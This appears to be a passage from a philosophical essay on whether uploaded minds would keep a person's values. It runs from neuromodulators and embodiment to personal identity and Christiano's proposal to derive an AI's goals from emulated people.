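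His main worry is about the brain itself. Many advocates of emulation hope to copy a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, without having to understand how the brain works. But a connectome leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons behave and can switch an entire circuit on or off. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, they affect every neuron and every connection. Drugs that act on them can make a person calm or excited within minutes, probably without altering the map.

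Mandelbaum connects this to motivation. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and he takes seriously a theory, associated with the philosopher Ned Block, that feelings require the biology of brains. If so, an upload might feel nothing and therefore want nothing. It might not even have beliefs, because many theories hold that a state is a belief partly because it combines with desires to produce action. Mandelbaum says such uploads would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to motivate.

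The argument combines two problems that need different solutions. If the trouble is only that a connectome omits chemicals, engineers could emulate the chemicals too. Mandelbaum accepts this possibility, which he calls subneural functionalism, but says it would make emulation much harder and, in the worst case, require copying the brain molecule by molecule. If feelings need living tissue, however, a more detailed emulation would not help. He claims only that nobody has ruled out a need for living tissue. Two other leading theories of consciousness would allow an upload to feel. One holds that a state is conscious when the person has a thought about it, and the other that a state is conscious when it is available to many parts of the mind at once.

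It is also uncertain whether wanting requires feeling. On the most widely held theory of desire, wanting is a disposition to act, so an upload without feelings could still want the salmon to survive and keep opposing dams. But if it never felt fear or relief about the salmon, it would be doing what Mara's values required without fully having those values.

An emulation with some of the chemistry missing or wrong might be more likely than one that wants nothing. It might still care about the salmon, but much less than Mara did, or so much that it neglected everything else. This error would be hard to detect from what the upload said about its values, since it could describe them exactly as she had.

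Emulation still had far to go when Mandelbaum wrote. Biologists had mapped the connections of *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, in 1986, but he says that more than thirty years later they still had little idea what most of those connections did. A human brain has nearly 100 billion neurons. In 2014 Anders Sandberg, a leading advocate of whole brain emulation, put the chance of achieving it by 2064 at 50%. He made that estimate before AI began to speed up scientific research, so it may be too cautious about the engineering, though faster research would not by itself settle whether an upload could feel.

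### Whose promise was it?

Mandelbaum treats embodiment as a practical matter, but Cappuccio (2017), in *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory*, thinks it conflicts with uploading more fundamentally. If minds are essentially embodied, which mind someone has depends on the details of the body that makes it up. Uploading depends on the assumption that a mind is a pattern that can move between bodies or machines and remain the same mind. Cappuccio considers this assumption a bigger problem than whether a computer could be conscious, though he asks whether the embodied view can refute it.

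Hauskeller (2012) points out in *My Brain, My Mind, and I* that two copies of *Ulysses* contain the same story but are still two books. Similarly, an upload could think, feel and remember exactly as Mara did without being Mara. One could object that a mind is more like the story than the copy, but Hauskeller replies that a story needs a reader, and two people absorbed in the same page don't become one person.

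This matters for some values and not for others. If the upload is a new person, she can still want the salmon to survive, because that wish isn't about who she is. But suppose she also wants to keep the promise she remembers making to her dying father. On Cappuccio's embodied view, Mara made that promise, and the upload has no father and has promised nothing. Similarly, she may love Jonah as her brother although she isn't his sister. She could keep the promise on Mara's behalf and go on loving Jonah for himself, but these values would be slightly different from Mara's.

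### Consulting people who exist only on a computer

Some AI researchers have suggested using emulated people to decide what a powerful AI should aim for. The best-known version is by the researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, borrows his title phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. To specify a goal indirectly is to describe a process that would arrive at it, instead of stating the goal itself. Christiano imagines an emulated person in a favourable setting, with plenty of time and computing power, who thinks until she decides what the AI should value. If *H* is a model of the person and *S* is the setting, the AI's goal is:

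*U* = *H*(*S*)

The AI could estimate what the person would decide, much as people predict their own future opinions, so nobody would have to run the emulation. Christiano believed this was the first precise description of a goal that was not obviously terrible, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

One way to define *H* without scanning a brain is to record a great deal of what a person does and choose the shortest program that would produce the same record. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, warns that if the laws of the universe are simple enough, that program might describe the entire universe. We would then have learned nothing about the person alone, because the program would include all of *E* as well as *B*.

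Other people interested in AI alignment object that such proposals put off the hard part. One critic says that they assume two extraordinarily powerful tools, one to produce an accurate model of a person and another to get the model to solve whatever problem we give it, but don't specify how to extrapolate anyone's values. The critic also expects non-human AI to arrive before anyone can emulate a human brain, and would rather have researchers directly study how people make decisions and how they would want to improve their decision-making. A defender replied that direct study would be better if anyone knew how to do it, but that delegating the question was the only promising approach so far. That seems a fair defence of working on the idea, but it doesn't make the emulated people's answers right, and those answers could depend heavily on *S*.

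If the emulated Mara spent centuries in a simulated valley, she might conclude that the salmon must survive and mean the simulated ones. An AI that took her literally could protect those and neglect the salmon in the real river. The simulation therefore has to keep her reliably connected to the things she valued when she entered it. She should know that she is an emulation and that the question concerns the world outside. She also needs information about that world, such as the genetic code of the fish in her old river and news of what is happening to them. She should have separate words for the things she left and the things around her. Someone like Petra, who had never known our world, would need even more help because she would start with no attachments to it.

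An emulated person would need company as well as facts, because someone who thought alone for centuries could not form new values by meeting others. But if the designers supply simulated people, they may partly decide what the emulated person ends up wanting, like whoever chose the order of Mara's two months. A later version of the proposal is meant to avoid this by consulting people who live in the real world under an AI's protection. Each of them chooses a somewhat wiser successor to decide on their behalf, and each successor does the same. The proposal was changed partly because people in a strange hypothetical setting might reach worse conclusions than real people would. Real people would also stay in contact with the river, so their word "salmon" would be much less likely to come to mean something other than the fish in it.
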